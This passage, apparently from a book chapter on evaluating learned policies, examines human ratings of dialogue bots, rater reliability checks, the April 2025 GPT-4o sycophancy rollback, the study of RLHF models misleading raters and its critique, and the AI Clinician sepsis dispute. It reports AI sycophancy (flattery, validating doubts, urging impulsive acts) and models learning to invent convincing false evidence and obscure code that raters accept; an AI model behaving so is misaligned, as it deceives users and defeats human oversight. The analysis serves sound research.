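where $N$ is the number of conversations and $G(N)$ is the number that were incomprehensible. (The paper prints this as $(1-G(N))/N$, evidently a slip, since that would make almost every score negative.) If 12 of 100 conversations make no sense, fluency is 0.88. The sentiment score is the share of conversations in which the user's mood improved.

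| Policy | Fluency | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded replies | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| KL-control | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Stochastic-action IQL | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Follow-the-Leading-Expert | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| MoE-VRL | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Gupta and colleagues designed the last three policies to exploit the division into experts. They conclude that these methods seem to do better than standard offline RL on both scores. However, only Follow-the-Leading-Expert beats IQL, a standard method, and its lead in sentiment is 0.04, with a margin of error of about ±0.12 at 100 conversations per policy. The ratings do support the broader claim that every policy trained by RL produced more positive conversations than plain imitation.

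The questions that workers answered also differed from the descriptions of the scores. Workers counted the sentences that looked like gibberish and said whether the conversation had a positive sentiment. A conversation that was cheerful throughout would pass the second test even if nobody's mood had improved, and one in which a desperate user became merely sad might fail it. The published spread of the fluency scores is too small for yes-or-no verdicts on whole conversations, so the researchers may have averaged the share of gibberish sentences instead. The 600 ratings amount to one per conversation, so there is no way to measure whether raters agreed.

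A larger problem is that the bot talked to a simulated user, so the workers had no real person's reactions to judge. In one published sample, the bot gives the length of its commute as "an hour and 8.5 hours", and the simulated user replies, "What do you do if you live that much time?" A person would probably have asked what the bot meant, or given up. The workers also counted gibberish across the whole conversation, so nonsense from DialoGPT, the simulated user, could lower the bot's score. Doing well with the simulated user did not guarantee good ratings from the workers either. Stochastic-action IQL earned the highest reward of any policy in the better of the two automatic tests on the same Reddit data, but the workers gave it the lowest sentiment score of the five policies trained by RL.

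### Talking to the policy and deciding whether to donate

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, used live conversations and measured what people did as well as what they thought. For training, they used about 1,000 recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. The language model GPT-3.5 processed each finished conversation and suggested better lines for the persuader. A second model, fine-tuned on the original conversations, generated a possible continuation from there, and a language model estimated the resulting donation. The researchers then trained their policy, Hindsight RL, by offline reinforcement learning (RL) on both the original and rewritten conversations.

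Fifteen users then talked with the agents, without knowing which was which, and scored them from 1 to 5. Each user could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 play donors in 400 conversations with each agent.

| Agent | Naturalness | Relevance | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to pick a strategy (ProCoT) | 3.7 | 3.6 | $0.51 | $0.40 |
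| GPT-3.5 with a search over strategies (GDP-ZERO) | 3.3 | 3.2 | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Imitation of the best original conversations | 3.6 | 3.8 | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Offline RL on conversations invented by GPT-3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | 2.3 | 3.4 | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Hindsight RL | 3.8 | 3.7 | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The agent that imitated the original conversations scored slightly higher for relevance than Hindsight RL, although Hong and colleagues write that Hindsight RL, their own agent, performed best on every measure. Among real donors, Hindsight RL led the next agent by five cents, but its donations had a standard deviation of 75 cents. The paper reports nine conversations per user, three with each agent, which is enough for only three of the six agents in the table. If nine is correct, each agent had about 22 conversations on average, far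 too few to detect a difference of five cents.

The researchers claim statistical significance only for the simulated donors, where the lead is 21 cents. They attribute the larger gap to the mix of personalities, since half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical and the agent handled such people best. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 both suggested the improved lines and played the donors, so the agent may have learned what works on GPT-3.5.

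The team repeated the exercise with emotional support. Fifteen users picked a problem, such as depression or a job crisis, from an existing set of counselling conversations and discussed it with five agents. Hindsight RL scored 4.2 for helpfulness, against 3.4 for the next best agents, and tied for first at 3.5 for skill in comforting. Users also rated their negative emotion before and after, and it fell by 1.7 points on a 5-point scale with Hindsight RL and by 1.4 with the runner-up. Some of that drop may be acting, because users had picked their problem from a list and discussed it up to 15 times, but they were better placed to judge whether the advice was practical.

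A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a reader's opinion that a conversation looks persuasive. But collecting donations required live users, and the results from 15 of them did not show which agent was best.

### Five ways of rating the same bots

The two studies differ in their bots, tasks and raters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rating method. Smith and colleagues kept the bots the same and varied the method. Their main bot was a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's research group. They compared it with three variants. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The second had only 90 million parameters. The third was trained on Reddit posts but not on the purpose-built conversations used in the later stage of training.

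The workers judged these bots in five ways:

- **Pairs of replies:** the worker chats, sees one reply from each bot on every turn and picks the better one, and the conversation continues from that reply.
- **Pairs of conversations:** the worker reads two finished conversations, each between a person and a different bot, and picks the better bot.
- **Pairs of self-chats:** the same, except that each bot has talked to itself.
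- **Single replies:** the worker chats with one bot and marks whether each reply is good.
- **Single conversations:** the same worker scores that bot from 1 to 5 at the end.

The table shows how often the main bot won, in per cent. For the last two methods, the researchers drew random samples of each bot's ratings and counted how often the main bot's were higher.

| Rival | Question | Pairs of replies | Pairs of conversations | Pairs of self-chats | Single replies | Single conversations |
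|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | Preferred | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| | More human | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| | More interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Smaller model | Preferred | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| | More human | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| | More interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| No conversation training | Preferred | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| | More human | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
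| | More interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

Side-by-side methods were best at distinguishing the bot with long replies from the one without a minimum length. Smith and colleagues suggest that the difference in length is much more obvious when raters see both bots together. Workers also had to explain their choices between replies. Those who chose the bot with long replies often used words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the other bot wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

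The bot without conversation training often gave replies that made little sense in context. Someone chatting with it would notice this at once when shown a more sensible reply alongside, but someone reading another person's conversation may not, which could explain why comparing pairs of conversations worked so much less well here. No method separated the large and small models by much, though the 1-to-5 score at the end of a chat did best. The researchers think small differences may only show over a whole conversation, but acknowledge that three pairs of bots are too few to establish general rules.

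They also tried mixing methods, with one judgement of a pair of replies for every five judgements of self-chats. The mixture still detected the difference in length well, with win rates of 73% to 81%, but win rates against the bot without conversation training were only 65% to 69%.

Smith and colleagues expected the main bot to be better and looked for the method that separated it most clearly from its rivals. This test measures a method's sensitivity, which is useful to a developer who wants an answer from few raters, but a sensitive method may detect the wrong thing. If people prefer longer replies when they compare two side by side but hardly care about length in an ordinary chat, the side-by-side result exaggerates a difference that users would barely notice. A win rate of 82% doesn't show whether the side-by-side judgement or the one made in an ordinary chat is closer to what users want.

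### Scoring rules, greetings and the day of the week

Part of the 93% comes from how the researchers added up the choices. When every choice counts equally, raters preferred the main bot to the one without conversation training 80% of the time. The researchers then left out the first reply and awarded each conversation to the bot that won more of the remaining five turns. Under this rule, a bot that wins three of the five turns in every conversation has a win rate of 100% instead of 60%. The researchers chose these settings because they produced larger gaps. When raters chose the more interesting bot, the plain count was 71%, about the same as the 70% from scores for single conversations.

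Leaving out the first reply makes a surprising difference. The smaller model won about 70% of first replies against the main bot, probably because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much more often. Final scores seem to depend more on how a conversation ends. Workers in the single-bot test marked every reply and gave a score at the end, and that score was more closely related to their marks for later replies. A bot that starts badly and recovers could therefore get a higher final score than one that starts well and gets worse.

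Scores for single bots also varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to test all four bots at the same time. They suspect the scores varied because different workers were available on different days. A difference between a new bot's score and an old bot's score from last year may therefore come from a change in workers.

To see how stable each method was, the researchers divided the ratings into 45-minute blocks of work and calculated the win rate in each block. The standard deviation between blocks was 14 to 16 percentage points for single conversations, 8 to 11 for pairs of replies and 6 to 9 for self-chats. Awarding each whole conversation to the bot that won most of its turns widened the gap between the bots, but it also raised the standard deviation for pairs of replies to between 13 and 24 points.

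Pairwise comparison is not always easier for raters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes an earlier machine translation experiment in which raters agreed more when they scored translations from 1 to 5 (Krippendorff's alpha 0.51) than when they chose the better of two (0.39). Choosing consistently is hard when two translations differ by a few words. Scores also let researchers correct for a rater who is always harsh or always generous. Both figures come from filtered data. The researchers removed inconsistent raters from the scoring data, and they removed translations on which raters disagreed from the comparison data.

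### Catching careless raters

Correcting for harshness does not help if a worker has paid no attention. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, point out that the organizers of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, discarded their live ratings because many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. Smith and colleagues excluded workers whose messages were very short, repetitive or offensive, but this method misses workers who chat properly and then choose ratings at random.

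Ji and colleagues check whether each worker's ratings are reliable. Each worker talks to six bots in random order, typing at least ten messages to each. Five of the bots are real, and the sixth is deliberately broken. It replies with random lines from other conversations, with some of the words replaced by words from elsewhere, producing sentences like "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school." After each conversation, the worker uses a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements, for example that the bot was fun or that it kept repeating itself. The researchers drop all of a worker's ratings unless that worker rated the broken bot significantly lower than the others, at the 5% level.

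Ji and colleagues' test requires workers to notice a large difference between bots, but not to agree with one another. It has an advantage over the usual check, which requires workers to give high scores to a few examples known to be good. Workers can pass that check by giving everything a high score, and Ji and colleagues report that many try this.

In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed (69%), and in the second, 139 of 248 did (56%). Those who failed spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed, so excluding fast workers would not have removed them. When two workers who passed had rated the same set of bots, their ratings most often had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. Agreement among workers who failed was close to random.

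The researchers converted each remaining worker's scores into standard deviations above or below that worker's own average, then averaged them for each of ten bots. The two runs used the same bots and instructions, and their overall scores correlated at 0.969. Six of the seven statements had correlations of about 0.9 or higher, while the statement about whether the bot was obviously a machine had a correlation of 0.646. In a third run, the researchers chose the topic instead of letting the workers choose, and the overall scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run.

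The ten bots varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among the six best bots, the published scores from the first two runs correlate at about 0.82. One of the six moved from sixth place to fourth, and the second and third swapped places. Tests for a difference between two bots at the 5% significance level gave the same result in both runs for 82% of comparisons. A team choosing between two good bots could therefore get a different answer by repeating the evaluation.

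The same team also carried out all three runs on the same marketplace. The results show that its procedure is repeatable, but an independent group would have to try it to find out how much the results depend on the team. Older results can be impossible to check in this way. In an early Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, the organizers reported a correlation of 0.93 between the ratings of Amazon employees and those of ordinary users, although the employees' scores were 20% lower. Ji and colleagues argue that such results will have little impact until others can obtain and replicate the methods.

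### Predicting whether users get what they asked for

People can judge a booking service by whether it succeeds at its task, which is more definite than whether it is fun to talk to. In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, without new conversations, the success of chatbots that help users with tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel.

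The usual automatic test takes the user's side of a recorded conversation and inserts the new bot's replies. The user's lines stay the same whatever the bot writes, so the user may thank it for a booking it never made. Lubis and colleagues instead trained a critic, a model that predicts the eventual reward of a reply. The reward is 1 if the conversation ends in success and 0 if it fails. The critic learns to satisfy

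$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi_e(s_{t+1}))$$

Here $s_t$ is the recorded conversation up to turn $t$, $a_t$ is the recorded reply, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\pi_e$ is the new policy being evaluated. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At each step, the earlier conversation comes from the records, and only the next reply comes from the new policy. This is fitted Q evaluation applied to dialogue, and it has the same weakness when the new policy's choices are rare in the records.

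The researchers compared the critic's estimates with the verdicts of Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker received a goal, talked to one of four bots, reported whether the bot had fulfilled the goal, and rated the bot from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 400 conversations per bot.

| Bot | Success, workers | Rating, workers | Critic's estimate | Success, usual automatic test | Success, simulated user |
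|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 90.8% | 4.34 | 52.5 | 67.2% | 83.3% |
| LAVA | 63.3% | 3.44 | 49.0 | 94.8% | 40.0% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 63.0% | 3.34 | 51.8 | 73.4% | 45.3% |
| HDSA | 55.3% | 3.09 | 49.0 | 74.5% | 25.9% |

The critic's estimates correlated positively with the success that workers reported (0.755) and with their ratings (0.713), while the usual automatic test correlated negatively with both (−0.460 and −0.397). Lubis and colleagues describe the critic's agreement with people as strong, but the correlations come from only four bots. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around 0.755 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with almost any correlation.

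The critic's estimates are also a poor guide to how often each bot succeeds. They span less than four points, while the success rates reported by workers span more than 35. The critic's estimate for LAVA+PLAS is almost three points higher than for LAVA, but workers found the two equally successful and rated LAVA slightly higher. LAVA+PLAS is the team's own bot, which learned by maximizing the estimates of a similar critic. LAVA learned by maximizing the usual automatic score. It scored 94.8% on that measure, compared with 82.3% for the humans in the original records, but succeeded 63% of the time with live workers. Each bot beat the other on the kind of score it was trained to maximize, but neither advantage carried over to the tests with workers.

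The simulated user in the last column came much closer to the workers' verdicts, with a correlation of 0.991 for success. Even with only four bots, the confidence interval starts at about 0.63. A hotel customer is easier to simulate than a sceptical donor, because the customer's requirements can be written down in advance and checked at the end. But developers need a new simulator for each kind of task. Lubis and colleagues recommend the critic mainly because it avoids that work and gives faster results during development.

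## A chatbot trained to win approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

LAVA, the booking bot trained to maximize an automatic score, did much better on that score than it did with live workers. Human ratings can mislead in the same way once a developer trains a policy on them. People approve of things other than good answers, such as flattery and confident mistakes, and a policy trained to win approval will produce more of whatever raises the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

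### How training enlarges a small bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common name for training a chatbot on a reward model, which predicts people's choices between replies. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two replies. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an equally accurate plain one 62% of the time. The two rewards then differ by about 0.5. If 20% of the chatbot's replies were flattering before training, the KL penalty that the MIT group used, with $c = 0.25$, multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by $e^{0.5/0.25} \approx 7.4$, and the share rises to 65%. With a weaker penalty, $c = 0.1$, it rises to 97%.

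Training has turned a mild preference among raters into the chatbot's normal behaviour, and new raters who share that preference will score the chatbot higher even though it is no more accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which preference data biases the reward in this way and the bias then changes a model's behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI explained the episode in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then in more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second account, the model writes new replies to prompts during reinforcement learning, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. ChatGPT's training is therefore not purely offline, unlike that of the MIT bots, which trained partly on users' sentiment and learned only from a fixed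 log.

Scoring new replies avoids some of the guesswork of offline RL, but it doesn't fix a reward that favours the wrong thing. An offline policy trained on logged approval would have the same weakness.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment. The button-based reward is a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown because neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

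### The launch decision

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour. The first was from tests on prepared datasets, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations (unrelated to off-policy evaluation). The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

The second came from A/B tests. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the company had also used thumbs ratings as one of the rewards in training, so the tests were not an independent check.

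The third came from experienced model designers, who talk to each new model at length before launch. According to OpenAI, some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return daily. But the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and too full of praise, and three employees said that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team named the problem in the channel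 but not in its formal test reports. The difference matters because a vague complaint about tone is easier to overrule than a specific complaint about sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned flattery; when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version had the problem too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

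OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and A/B test results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had said in its first statement that it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

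OpenAI still had a commercial reason to seek users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### When raters accept more wrong answers

OpenAI published no figures from its A/B tests, and there is no correct answer for how much praise a user deserves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on tasks with known answers, so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

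In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by the model was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgements. They judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them.

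The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and the other predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest official tests, which imitated the raters' habit of trying a few simple cases.

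| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Question answering, judgements on the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape language models, gives the change in correctness as −1.8 for the model trained on general preferences. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so raters were more willing after training to accept wrong outputs on the same questions. When the reward was based on judgements of the task, the raters' final error rate was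 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The raters used the full three minutes on questions from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one line of argument where the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find.

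Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the question-answering task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not distinguish true answers from plausible ones. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, it judged that about 87% lacked enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can still learn to give convincing answers, but rarely correct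 ones.

They repeated the training on general preferences with the full passages, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern may therefore depend on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text. They did not repeat the test with human raters or rerun the other two cases, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

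The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. It added that shortened inputs are common in practice. The critics object that the team's paper never mentions this choice.

No one disputes that the raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such models. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss the harm when the reward cannot measure factual accuracy, but its percentages are a poor estimate of what happens in a well-built system.

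### Approval of newer models

In a later study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments, 2,405 participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality than critical ones.

In one of these experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some of that conviction may have been justified. But the effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

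Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral version, so their participants may have rated criticism lower rather than flattery higher. Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four chatbots by giving GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, and had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of them. The accuracy column shows how often each chatbot's final answer was right in a separate test, after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one.

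| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| None (ordinary model) | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary model |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary model |

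On 5-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary model. Users therefore rated the most accurate version lower, and their ratings did not distinguish the ordinary model from one that gave way almost every time. However, these users were discussing matters of opinion and did not see the accuracy test. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, not just its readiness to agree, so users may have rated the accurate version lower because it seemed cold. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

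The wording of the question also matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked only which chatbot people wanted to keep talking to would learn little about how useful people found the advice.

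*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in ordinary use. The researchers studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions that depended on the user's own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and they allow that some people may really want to defer to a chatbot.

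### Quick votes and expert unease

The A/B tests of GPT-4o may have accurately measured how much users enjoyed the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained after the release as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the company has not said what share of all users disliked the update. If most users did enjoy it, a larger A/B test would have produced the same result with more statistical certainty, because the mistake was treating enjoyment as a measure of good advice.

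Users also give a thumbs-up to a single reply, before they have had time to discover that the chatbot praises everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who stopped trusting its feedback once they realized that it would validate any position. Some lost motivation because their confidence had depended on flattery. Others valued the validation and found it therapeutic, so users would still have disagreed if they had given their ratings later, when they knew more about the chatbot.

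There is still a good case for collecting feedback from large numbers of users. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and no panel of testers could cover everything they did with it. Users also often know things that testers don't, such as whether a suggested repair fixed their computer. The public exposed the update's sycophancy within two days of its release, which OpenAI had gone ahead with despite testers' doubts. Users' approval is least reliable when they can't check the answer or when the answer is about them.

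The expert testers were right about GPT-4o, but the case is well known because the launch went badly. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so their false alarm rate is unknown. They did have two advantages over the users in the A/B tests. They knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and spent a long time looking for departures from that behavior, and the new reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than the testers' own reactions. Testers would lose the second advantage if a developer began using their verdicts as a reward.

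## Sepsis doses scored against the choices of three intensive care consultants

In a small 2020 study of sepsis treatment, three intensive care consultants, who are senior specialists in British hospitals, entered the doses they would give. They saw no recommendations, whereas the people who rated the chatbots had seen what the chatbots wrote. The researchers measured how closely two learned policies agreed with the consultants' doses. One was the AI Clinician, whose developers had objected a year earlier to treating doctors as the gold standard.

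### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics for the infection, and with fluid and vasopressors to keep enough blood flowing to the organs. Too little of either fluid or vasopressors can leave low blood pressure untreated, while excess fluid builds up in the body and excess vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment advice from AI, notes that these decisions strongly affect patients' outcomes on average, but their effect on any one patient is largely unknowable. Researchers therefore have no list of correct doses to score a policy's recommendations against.

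Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar measurements, which served as the patient states. The policy chooses from a grid of 25 treatments like the one described earlier, whose highest levels are more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute. The reward was +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying.

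The developers counted how often each dose in each state led to each other state, and used these frequencies to calculate the value of every dose:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives dose $a$ moves to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$. The last term is the value of the best dose in the new state, multiplied by $\gamma = 0.99$ so that later rewards count slightly less. The AI Clinician recommends the dose with the highest value. The developers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times to keep the system from recommending treatments that doctors rarely gave.

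Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician from different groupings of the data, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, weighted importance sampling estimated the AI Clinician's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave but recommended vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with 17% in the records. They concluded that the value of its choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors' choices. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* presented the work to the public, though nobody had yet treated a patient on the policy's advice and the developers were calling for trials in hospitals.

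### The dispute of 2019

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that, in the developers' charts, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They blamed the bias described earlier, in which importance sampling drops the sickest patients, and argued that the AI Clinician's score had the same flaw.

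They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single step. The summary of that step may then show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a policy could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it. A reward based only on survival doesn't correct this, because it doesn't include blood pressure during treatment.

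Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Its estimated value was well above the doctors'. But for one patient it recommended no treatment for hours while the mean arterial pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They called their system a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use, and accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse. On the no-drug policy, they agreed that the estimator had kept only the healthiest patients, but said the AI Clinician could not have benefited in this way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do. This shows that the policy had not simply learned to withhold drugs, but its score may still be biased because it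 also depends most on patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy.

The developers had a stronger case against the re-creation, which used different patients and a different model, so the AI Clinician may not share its failures. They also questioned the single example. The patient's real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which the developers called very unusual and probably due to missing data. However, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later study by a team that included some of the same developers, found that doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid in 53.7% of the recorded steps with a pressure below 55. Still, a single step like this is easier to explain than ten hours of low pressure.

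The developers also tested their table of transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, close to the real figure of 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but weak evidence that it is accurate for doses that doctors seldom gave. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the dose the AI Clinician recommended no more than 5% of the time.

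The two sides differed most over whether the doctors' choices should be the standard. Jeter and colleagues observed that about two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, and inferred that these patients did not need the AI Clinician. The developers "respectfully and strongly" disagreed, because the inference assumes that the doctors were right. They cited a randomized trial in which giving a vasopressor earlier than usual improved the control of shock, the dangerously low blood pressure that severe sepsis can cause. That trial supports earlier vasopressors in general, but it did not test the AI Clinician's doses.

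### What the consultants did

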